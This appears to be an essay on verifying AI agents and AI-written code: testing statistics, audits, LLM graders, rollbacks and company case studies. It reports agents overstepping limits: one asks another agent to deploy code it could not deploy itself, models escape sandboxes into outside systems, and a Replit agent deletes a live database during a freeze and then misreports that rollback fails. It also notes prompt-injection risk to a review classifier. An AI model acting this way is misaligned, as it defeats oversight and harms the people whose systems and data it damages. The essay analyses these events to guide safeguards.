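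Combining several less reliable programs doesn't remove the need for long testing, because their failures may not be independent. If three versions vote on each result, and each fails independently once in a million runs, a system that runs once a second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence the chance could be as high as about one in 100. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Proving that simultaneous failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. An organisation that multiplies together the miss rates of several AI reviewers is assuming, without proof, that the reviewers miss errors independently.

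Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely make decisions but can be tested quickly. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Few agents qualify, since a single run can take minutes and someone has to judge whether the result was right.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using more kinds of evidence. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini explain that they had also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from the system's structure. Combining this evidence with testing supports stronger claims than testing alone, but often still falls several orders of magnitude short of the dependability required. They reject the fixed limits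 that readers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible, but the results are only as trustworthy as the simulation and the method of judging the answers.

The number of attempts matters as well as the failure rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a harmful task with four steps, each of which an agent failed in all ten test attempts. Under their assumptions, this record is enough to conclude that the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same conclusion holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in real use than in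 testing.

An organisation can reduce the number of error-free cases it needs by starting from what it already knows. Conservative Bayesian methods update a limited prior belief with test results, using pessimistic assumptions about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The reduction can be small. In a driving example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting counted for as much as about 120 in a new one. The organisation can collect the remaining evidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to do this called confidence bootstrapping, in which a vehicle's clean record in limited deployment justifies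 each expansion.

Active attempts to make an agent fail can also be more informative than ordinary cases. Kaur considers a team of attackers that would break an unsafe agent 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, Kaur calculates that this is as much evidence that the agent is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts would be that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The attackers' success rates are illustrative, and an organisation would need unsafe agents to practise on to estimate its own. If the attackers succeed equally often against safe and unsafe agents, their failure provides no evidence that an agent is safe.

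Adding a different kind of check helps more than duplicating an existing one. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that makes high reliability easier to support by pairing a complex system with one simple enough that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail is at most the complex system's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the simple one has a fault. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 1,000 cases, and engineers are 99% sure that a short program blocking such payments is free of faults. The chance of a forbidden payment is then at most one in 100,000 per case. No feasible test of the agent alone could show this with as little effort. Nobody could be similarly confident that a second language model is free of faults.

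An organisation can also limit the damage a failure could do. If an agent cannot access the production database, nobody has to prove that the agent would rarely delete it. Littlewood and Strigini add that when the evidence still falls short, the choice is between not using the system and openly accepting a higher risk, and that this is a social and political decision that more engineering analysis cannot settle.

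### Errors that nobody reports

All these calculations depend on counting failures correctly. Vercel tracks reverts and rollbacks weekly, which should catch a change that breaks its sign-up page but may miss one that puts a slightly wrong figure on a dashboard, because nobody reverts a change they believe is correct. Engineers also sometimes fix a fault with a new change, which leaves no revert to count. Complaints miss failures too, since a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to report it.

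Auditing a random sample of the outputs released without review gives an estimate of their failure rate. Suppose an agent releases 20,000 outputs in a month, and auditors find four bad ones in a random sample of 500. The estimated failure rate is 0.8%, or 160 bad outputs that month. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.0%, so the true number could plausibly be between 44 and 407.

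Auditors also miss some bad outputs. If they catch 60% of the faults planted in a separate test, the estimate rises to 0.8% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3%, which is 267 bad outputs. If customers complained about 12 that month, complaints revealed fewer than one in 20. Even if the auditors were perfect and had found nothing wrong in their 500, the month could still have contained up to 119 bad outputs.

A company can audit its riskiest outputs more heavily as long as it weights the results. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 outputs involve payments, and auditors read 250 of those and 250 of the rest. They find five bad outputs among the payments (2%) and one among the rest (0.4%). Applying each rate to its own group gives an estimate of 20 bad payment outputs and 76 other bad outputs, or 96 in total. Applying the combined rate of six in 500 to all 20,000 outputs would give 240.

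### Using a model to grade the rest

Auditing by hand is slow, so organisations often have a model grade the outputs. When failures are rare, most of what the grader flags may be false alarms. If it flags a share t of bad outputs and a share f of good ones, and the true failure rate is p, the share it flags overall is f + (t − f) × p. Rearranging gives a corrected estimate:

p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

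Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent formula and estimate t and f from a small set of outputs that people have also graded. This set can contain a larger share of bad outputs than real work does, provided the grader's t and f are the same in both. Including more bad outputs helps because a random sample of 500 might contain only four, far too few to estimate t.

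Suppose the grader flags 525 of the month's 20,000 outputs (2.6%) and, judging by the human-graded set, it flags 80% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. Correcting for these error rates gives a failure rate of 0.8%, or 160 bad outputs, less than a third of the number flagged. But this estimate depends heavily on the share of good outputs that the grader flags. If that share is 2.5% instead of 2%, the failure rate is only 0.16%, or 32 bad outputs. Even 500 good outputs graded by people are too few to distinguish 2% from 2.5% reliably.

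The human grades may therefore be more useful as a direct sample than for correcting the grader's estimate. Lee and colleagues found that with a grader that is right about 99% of good outputs and 99% of bad ones, the correction gives a more precise estimate than direct sampling only if the failure rate is above about 1%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise. One was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

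*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same correction into a pass-or-fail test that allows for uncertainty about t and f. The test limits the chance of passing an unreliable model, but it is much less likely to pass a good one than if the grader's error rates were known exactly. The paper's main illustration tests a failure limit of 25% using 100 human grades and 10,000 model grades. A limit of 0.1% would be far harder to test this way.

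When failures are rare, a grader is better used to choose which outputs people read. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that passes low-confidence cases to a person. People can also read everything the grader flags, plus a random sample of the rest. In the example, they would find about 128 bad outputs among the 525 flagged. If they also read 500 of the other 19,475 and found nothing wrong, they could say with 95% confidence that the month's outputs included at most about 245 bad ones, assuming they graded correctly. A random audit of the same total size would give a limit of about 280, but would find only about eight bad outputs for staff to correct.

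## Limiting the damage of a bad release

An organisation can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, even though testing can't rule out a disastrous one. If it can notice a bad release quickly and undo it, the loss L in the rule p × d × L > c is small, and review before release is worth less. In the earlier example, a $50 review prevented $60 of expected loss. If safeguards cut the cost of a bad output from $20,000 to $2,000, the same review prevents only $6. Krentsel and colleagues argue similarly for letting routine software changes rely on cheap automated checks, and reserving realistic testing and human attention for changes that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse.

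### Which releases can be undone

This argument works only if a bad release is both visible and reversible. A wrong figure on a dashboard is easy to correct but may go unnoticed for months. If an agent publishes a password by mistake, an alert may go off within a minute, but strangers may already have copied it.

| Action | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Nothing, if nobody has used the edit |
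| Turning on a feature that has an off switch | Turn it off | Effects on people who used it |
| Deploying new code to a web service | Roll back to the old version | Failed requests and any bad data the code wrote |
| Deleting database records | Restore a backup | Loss of anything added since the backup |
| Paying a refund | Ask for the money back | Whatever the customer doesn't return |
| Releasing a mobile app | Release a corrected version | Faulty copies on phones that haven't updated |
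| Sending an email | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient has read or done |
| Giving a patient a drug | Treat the effects | Possibly all of the harm |

Preparation can make an action easier to undo. If a team deletes a database column, it can't return to an older program that reads that column. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) advises adding the replacement column first and keeping both working until the team is sure of the change. A company could also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or hide records for a month before erasing them, though a delay helps only if something checks the output in the meantime.

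Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In Anthropic's study of agents, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so sending just those to a person would mean about eight interruptions per 1,000 calls. The company deploying the agent should list these actions itself, because an agent can be wrong about what it can undo.

### The arithmetic of exposure

The number of requests that a faulty change affects depends on how much traffic it receives and how long it stays in place. If a service handles 100,000 requests a minute and takes ten minutes to detect a change that spoils every request it receives, the change spoils 1 million requests when it receives all traffic and 10,000 when it receives 1%. If removing the change takes another five minutes, the totals rise to 1.5 million and 15,000.

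Limiting traffic helps less with rare faults, because it also slows their discovery. Suppose a change spoils one request in 100,000. By the zero-failure rule, the new version must handle about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of producing even one failure. That takes three minutes at full traffic and five hours at 1%, but the expected number of failures by then is three either way. Limiting traffic still reduces the harm done after the first failure, while an alarm fires and the rollback runs.

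Staged releases offer less protection against faults that take a long time to appear. According to paddo, Vercel releases changes to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. If a fault appears after 20 hours, this schedule exposes as many requests as 3.4 hours of full traffic would, 83% fewer than an immediate full release. If the fault takes three weeks to appear, the reduction is less than 4%, because everyone has had the change for most of that time.

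Changes to AI products can cause faults that take weeks to identify. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about the quality of Claude Code to three changes. One of them, an instruction to be less wordy, made the code worse. According to paddo, the company had tested that change internally for several weeks, and its evaluations had shown no decline. Anthropic promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for such changes. The broader tests may matter most, because a gradual rollout is little use without a measurement that can reveal the fault.

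### Narrow permissions

The most direct safeguard is to deny an agent any access it doesn't need. An automated reviewer sometimes misjudges an action, but an agent without the password to a database can't delete it. This doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access it does need. An agent that pays refunds can still pay a wrong one, but a limit of $200 per refund and $5,000 per day keeps an overnight fault from costing more than a day or two's allowance.

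Permissions can also fail when agents work together. At Anthropic, an agent responds to alerts by reading logs and finding the cause, and sometimes it writes a fix. Clinton explains that it has permission to write documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but not to deploy anything. After a model upgrade, the agent, on its own initiative, messaged another Claude agent on Slack that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the request.

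The first agent had no deployment rights, but its permission to post messages let it reach an agent with wider powers. An agent's real permissions therefore include whatever other agents will do when it asks. Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on the model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. The timing supports this, since a company that had watched the older model for months might have concluded that the agent would never try this.

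Human review worked here because it applied to the code change, whichever agent requested it. A rule that covered only the first agent would not have applied to the request. Anthropic still lets its agents message each other, and gives each one its own identity and the minimum permissions for its job.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox's limits also apply to programs that the agent writes. Anthropic's developers run coding agents on remote machines that can contact only approved internet addresses. If an agent follows an attacker's planted instruction to send company data to any other address, the connection fails. The sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and data can still leave through an approved address.

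Isolation also fails to limit damage when it is weaker than its designers believe. In three of 141,006 test runs cited by Krentsel and colleagues, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and accessed the production systems of three organisations, even though their prompts stated that they had no internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents also escaped a test environment and accessed outside systems. Krentsel and colleagues recommend verifying the isolation before a test starts and limiting the damage in case it fails.

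### Releases that nobody watches

Software companies were deploying code unattended well before AI agents wrote much of it. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud division, described its method in comments to the US standards agency NIST, which reproduce a 2020 article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori. A team member must approve every change before it is merged. A program called a pipeline then tests and deploys the change, usually with no engineer watching.

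The pipeline first runs the change in copies of the production system, then releases it to "one box", such as a single machine, which typically serves at most 10% of requests in its part of the network. If that goes well, the pipeline updates the remaining machines in batches, usually with no more than a third out of service at once. The rollout begins in a region with few requests, moves to a busy one where customers are likely to use every part of the new code, and then covers several regions at a time.

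The AWS pipeline waits at least an hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region, a delay AWS accepts so that nobody has to watch the release.

Automatic health checks track measures such as error rates, response times and memory use throughout the release. If one crosses its limit, the pipeline starts restoring the previous version, often before the on-call engineer responds to the alert. The single machine running the new version has its own alarms because its failures can barely change the average for the whole service. If the new version fails on 5% of its requests but handles 1% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

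The pipeline can also wait for a minimum number of requests before continuing a release, such as 100 calls to a particular function. A hundred calls give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the change breaks 3% of calls, but only about a 10% chance if it breaks one in 1,000. The pipeline will not start a release while an alarm is active. Teams avoid releases at night and on weekends, when it takes longer to reach someone who can help with recovery. An urgent fix can be released faster, but only after very experienced engineers have examined it, and people then monitor the release.

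AWS's account is good evidence that releases can be safe with nobody watching, but weaker evidence that it is safe to release code nobody has read. Liguori calls code review a critical step because it is the last time an engineer approves the change. Some teams also have reviewers check whether existing monitoring covers the change and whether the team could roll it back without trouble. A company that removes the reviewer needs another way to check both, because the later safeguards depend on them.

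It is less clear how well health checks distinguish bad changes from good ones. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe deployed its main services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%). Reliability stayed above 99.999%, but Stripe didn't report how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

Health checks miss faults that produce no errors, such as a wrong price that loads quickly. Changes made outside the pipeline can also bypass them. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare produced an oversized data file, which crashed the software that relays its customers' traffic and caused an outage of nearly six hours. Partly for this reason, AWS puts settings through pipelines with the same checks as code. Microsoft's Azure Front Door service had both a staged rollout and a saved configuration that worked, but it was still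 down for eight and a half hours in October 2025 because no test had covered the two versions of its control system together.

### Rollback and stop controls

A rollback restores the old program but not the data that the new one has changed. If the new version has saved records in a format that the old one can't read, going back may cause a second failure. AWS checks for this problem by running the two versions side by side before production. A rollback also prevents further mistaken emails and payments but doesn't correct those already sent, so the company needs a separate procedure for that.

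A stop control lets a person halt an agent or switch off a feature without deploying anything. Engineers have to build it in advance, because adding one during an outage requires the kind of release they are trying to avoid. It works well against harm that builds up slowly, such as a run of badly worded replies to customers, but it can be too slow for faster mistakes. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports a database deletion that took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code at about 466 files a second. Someone who needed 30 seconds to notice and press stop would have saved most of those files but still lost about 14,000. An automatic limit of, for example, 100 deletions without approval would have stopped it within the first second.

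### Attributable logs

An attributable log records which agent took each action and on whose authority. It helps staff work out what to undo after a bad release, though it doesn't stop the first one. If an agent pays one refund under a misread policy, staff can search the log for every other refund it paid for the same reason. Clinton says Anthropic sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to its central security log, along with the signals behind each decision. Security staff can then set alerts for unusual behaviour, much as they would for an employee who might be misusing access.

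The record of what an agent did should come from the systems it acts on, because the agent's own account may be wrong. One of the best-known agent accidents looked worse than it was because the agent described it incorrectly.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A code freeze was in place, which banned changes to the system, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

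The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said that it did work and that he recovered the data. Without a working way to restore data, the same kind of mistake can do far more damage. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that erased months of work.

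Replit had no technical barrier between the agent and the live database. The freeze and the approval rule existed only as instructions, and the agent had enough access to violate both. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating development databases from production ones. The company also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

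A human approver would probably have refused to let the agent delete a live database during a freeze, provided the request made clear what the command would do. But the system would have had to block the agent until the approver answered. Separating development from production is the better remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the request correctly.

### The AWS cost-tool outage

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, a tool AWS customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Reuters' summary of that report. The Decoder's summary adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally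 required for such changes.

Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave someone too much access, and says the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customers contacted it about the interruption. It also says that a second AWS outage reported by the Financial Times never happened, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

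The two accounts differ more on blame than on which safeguard failed. In both, someone had broader permissions than intended, and an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also gets any granted by mistake. Amazon is right that a person could have deleted the same environment, but an engineer who knows the service may hesitate before replacing all of it to make a change.

A second approver would probably have helped, because deleting a live environment is a rare and conspicuous request that a colleague who knew the service would have had good reason to question. Amazon seems to agree, since it later added mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards. If the Financial Times is right that engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes, approval from the engineer already using it was not enough.

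### Amazon's retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw an internal document listing "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting about the incidents.

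The Financial Times also reported a new rule at Amazon. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on any change they made with AI assistance. Such a rule would give much more work to the people with the least spare time, and the evidence on rare faults suggests that they would catch a smaller share of faults as a result.

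Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that it has no rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It says the incidents were unrelated, none involved AI-written code, and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the incident to systems that let a user error have a broader impact than it should have, and says it has since updated its internal guidance. It calls the meeting a routine review of operations, and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

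Business Insider, citing internal documents, described a different measure. According to NDTV's summary of its report, engineers working on about 335 critical systems would need two people to review each change and would have to use a formal documentation and approval tool for 90 days. The report and Amazon's denial could both be true, because the requirement applies whether or not an engineer used AI.

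The same documents suggest which safeguards were missing. Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to an incident on 2 March that caused 120,000 lost orders. According to the documents, the 5 March outage caused 6.3 million lost orders and resulted from a production change that had skipped the formal approval process. More generally, Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists changes that affected too much at once, corrupted data and bypassed authorisation rules among the causes of the incidents.

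The 2 March incident is probably the one with the outdated wiki. If so, a person was already between the AI and the release and acted on the AI's bad advice. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date. On 5 March, the change bypassed the existing approval process, so another sign-off rule would have achieved little unless the deployment system enforced it. AWS's pipeline enforces approval by refusing to deploy any change that lacks it.

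Staged rollout could have reduced the loss even if every reviewer had missed the fault. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders over six hours, an average of 175,000 every ten minutes. At that rate, if the change had first reached 1% of shoppers and an automatic check had removed it after ten minutes, Amazon would have lost about 1,750 orders. This estimate assumes engineers could have introduced the change gradually and reversed it cleanly, which is harder when a change corrupts data that the whole site shares.

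## Companies that merge code without human approval

Several companies now let some code merge without human approval, and in 2026 they began to publish how they choose which code qualifies. These companies are probably more careful than most. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but only 14% said they had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and organisations that rely on agents to review code may also have humans review it.

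### Vercel's risk labels

Vercel's largest repository holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. Every change used to need human approval, and the average change waited 29 hours to merge. Vercel found that more than half of those approvals had no comments and 18% took less than five minutes.

The company now has a Gemini model read each pull request and label it high-risk or low-risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high-risk and still need human review. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features behind a switched-off flag count as low-risk and can merge without it. The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, so that the label is based on the code rather than the title. Whatever the label, fixed rules require human review of any change that touches 100 or more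 files or any code with designated owners.

Vercel tuned the classifier to prefer false alarms, but it labels a change low-risk by default when it finds no evidence of risk. It labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high-risk, and the ownership rule would stop some of those it mislabels. The label reflects how much harm a change could do, not whether the change is correct. Vercel describes no separate AI search for bugs in low-risk changes, so finding those bugs is mostly left to the tests.

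Vercel rolled out the system in three phases. For about three weeks, the classifier ran in shadow mode while engineers adjusted its instructions. Next, everyone could see the labels and report wrong ones. In the third phase, low-risk changes started to merge without a reviewer. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate passed 5.1% (three times its usual 1.7%), if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system.

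Setting the stop conditions in advance was good practice, because a team that has spent weeks on a system will be tempted to explain away bad results. But the revert limit was loose. Engineers reverted 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people did review, so the revert rate for unreviewed changes could have reached ten times that without ending the trial.

Engineers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes and two of the 513 reviewed ones, too few to show whether review made a difference. Across all 1,184 low-risk changes, the revert rate was 0.17%, a tenth of the usual rate for the whole repository. That low rate came from choosing easy changes, so comparing the unreviewed changes with the usual rate would wrongly credit the removal of review.

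Review of low-risk changes was now voluntary, and 43% of them still got one. If authors asked for it when they felt unsure, the reviewed group was the riskier one from the start. (The 43% also means that at most 57% of changes could have skipped review during the trial, so Vercel's headline figure of 58% must come from another period or another way of counting.)

About 70% of these voluntary reviews contained no comments, and reviewers formally requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. The 0.9% can stand in for p × d in the rule p × d × L > c. If a review costs $25 and every change request prevented a real fault, the average fault would have to cost about $2,800 for reviews to break even. A misaligned button won't cost that much, though a broken sign-up form might. Reviewers also get some problems fixed through ordinary comments, so the break-even cost is probably lower.

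The one rollback that followed an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. Vercel hoped that people would review risky changes better once they had fewer easy ones to read. Reviewers got to large, risky changes sooner, in 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. But the share of high-risk changes they rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%, even though each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Vercel seems to have measured this increase in the second phase, when every change still needed a reviewer, so the visible label is a more likely cause than the lighter load.

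The busiest period for merges at Vercel also moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m., and the weekend share of merges rose by 6.3 percentage points. AWS teams avoid releasing at those times because help is harder to reach. Vercel has seen no harm from the shift so far, and rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9.

The classifier reads text that the author controls, so an attacker could try to write text that gets a change labeled low-risk. Vercel gives the model no tools, accepts only the two labels as output, strips invisible characters and never auto-approves first-time contributors. It says the worst outcome of a successful attack is that one low-risk change gets approved. That understates the danger, because an attacker would be trying to get a risky change mislabeled as low-risk.

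### Thresholds at Meta

Meta had a larger backlog. In a year, the average change merged by a person roughly doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, implying about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR. It gives each change a risk score that predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. The acceptable level of risk depends on where the change came from.

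| Source of the change | Share of changes safe enough to qualify | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program, such as one that renames a function everywhere | No score needed | Engineers vet the program once |
| An AI agent following an approved set of instructions | The safest 50% | 60 days without an incident, and a daily cap |
| Other AI agents | The safest 20% | Meta has vetted the source |
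| A person | The safest 5% | The author has an eligible role and an on-call team |

Each organisation inside Meta can change these defaults. One effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

People probably face the strictest limit because their changes vary more. A set of instructions for a task such as deleting unused code produces the same kind of change thousands of times, so its record is good evidence of how the next change will turn out.

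An AI reviewer must also read every change except those from fixed programs. It must place each part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting, extra logging or the removal of unused code, with at least eight out of ten confidence. Any warning sign sends the change to a person. RADAR excludes open-source code and code that affects financial reporting. When RADAR approves an agent's change, it waits before merging so that a person can still object. A person's change goes through two steps. The first lets the author merge at once and get a review afterwards. The second, which is stricter, waives that review.

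By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. On its busiest days, it reviewed about 25,000. Engineers reverted its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

Much of that gap would exist even if RADAR's review had no effect. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have less than half the average incident rate before anyone reviewed them, and RADAR accepts a far narrower set. The paper also calculates incident and revert rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. If all the incidents and reverts came from changes it did merge, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times higher. The incident rate would still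 be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be just over half.

According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is unclear. Such judgments are hard to make fairly in hindsight, and the experts seem to have worked for Meta, but no other company published even this much evidence on whether human review would have helped.

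The paper's evidence is weakest on how far a company can lower its threshold, which is what other companies most need to know. Meta moved one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety held. However, the incident and revert rates they give for this test are the totals for the whole programme. They don't report rates before and after the move, or for the newly eligible changes. Some of the speed figures are also doubtful. The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but no time can fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that changes with human review took more than three or four times as long.

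Review also spreads knowledge. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how a system fits together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Adams and colleagues mention a network analysis of how automated review affects this learning. They say the trade-off is currently favourable because RADAR handles a different kind of change from those that people usually review, but that this may shift as automation expands. Their results section doesn't include the analysis, so readers can't check the conclusion. It is plausible for now, since people learn little from reviewing changes such as the deletion of unused code.

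### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, reported in *AI is approving our pull requests* (April 2026) that agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that more than 19% of all pull requests merge with no human reviewer.

At Intercom, separate agents check whether the author has described the problem well, whether the code matches the description, whether the logic holds and whether anything looks unsafe. They also trace the change's effects through the rest of the code. In a test on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line wording change, which the engineers thought was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. The system doesn't approve large changes, so authors must split them up. Any engineer can still ask for a human review. Code reaches production about 12 minutes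 after it merges, and the engineer who shipped it is expected to watch it and be ready to roll it back, so a person is still responsible for each change after release.

A pilot of just over 100 pull requests ended with no reverts. By the zero-failure rule, this rules out a revert rate above about 3%. Over the next four weeks, Intercom merged another 497 changes that Claude wrote and the system approved. Intercom gives no separate revert count for those changes.

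Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For code that runs in the browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom concludes that its automated approval applies a standard at least as high as its human reviewers did.

The figures don't isolate changes merged without human approval, because they are grouped by author, not approver. If agents write about 93% of pull requests and only 19% merge on automated approval, then people probably approved roughly four in five AI-written changes, so the 0.53% mostly reflects AI-written code that had human approval.

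People may keep the hard work for themselves, so Intercom's lower revert rate for AI-written changes does not show that AI writes better code. Suppose engineers revert 0.25% of easy changes and 6% of hard ones, whoever wrote them. If 95% of the AI's changes are easy and only 10% of the humans' are, the revert rates are about 0.54% for AI and 5.4% for humans. These rates are very close to Intercom's, even though the example assumes no difference in skill or review.

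Danjou, a co-founder of Mergify, reports a smaller gap in the same direction. Mergify sells software that tests approved pull requests just before they merge. In its data from 477 teams, 1.9% of AI-assisted changes would have broken the main branch, compared with 4.4% of other changes. Comparing changes within the same repository controls for some differences between teams, but not for how hard the work was. These figures don't concern review either.

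Intercom reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, which is a good sign for its process as a whole. But the company was changing most of its development process that year to double its productivity, so it's impossible to say how much automated approval contributed. To isolate the effect of human review, Intercom would have to look only at changes its system approves and compare those that a person also approved with those that only the system approved, and it has the data to start doing so.

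### Checking samples after the merge

Anthropic moved towards automated approval during 2026. In March, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the company's review agents and said that approving a pull request was still a human decision. By August, Clinton was describing automated approvals within the company.

Anthropic decides how much of its code review to automate based on the code's risk. In some codebases, people must approve every change. In others, automated reviewers can approve changes, and the system records the signals and reasoning behind each approval. People later check a sample of these changes, weighted towards the riskier ones. A separate round of tests checks rules that must never be broken, such as that one user can't read another's data, and can trigger further manual review.

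It is unclear how much code Anthropic merges without human approval. Clinton writes that Claude produces about 80% of merged code and that an internal agent merges more than half of all code. He also writes that engineers are responsible for final approval and that agents don't merge code to production unchecked. An agent may merge a change that a person has already approved, so the share merged by agents doesn't show how much code nobody approved. Anthropic doesn't publish the unapproved share, the size of the sample, or a revert rate.

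Its method for introducing a new automated reviewer is better than most. The reviewer starts in shadow mode, posting comments that a person has to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Planting faults is the only direct way to measure what share of them a reviewer catches, and none of the other companies describes doing it with real code changes. Clinton gives no results.

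Even where a person does approve, the check may be light. In a process O'Reilly describes, the human reviewer of most changes skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles, and assumes that the agents have dealt with functional correctness. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that the Claude Code team still wants people for their expertise, for example in legal review. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. The lack of such a picture could also weaken the later sampling, because people contribute most when they know what the code is supposed to do.

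One team at OpenAI stopped requiring human review of code, though people may still review it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's application, which has about a million lines, all written by Codex. The team, which began with three engineers, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Codex checks its own work, asks other agents to review it, revises it until they all approve, and often merges it too. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails intermittently, the agents often rerun it later instead of delaying the merge.

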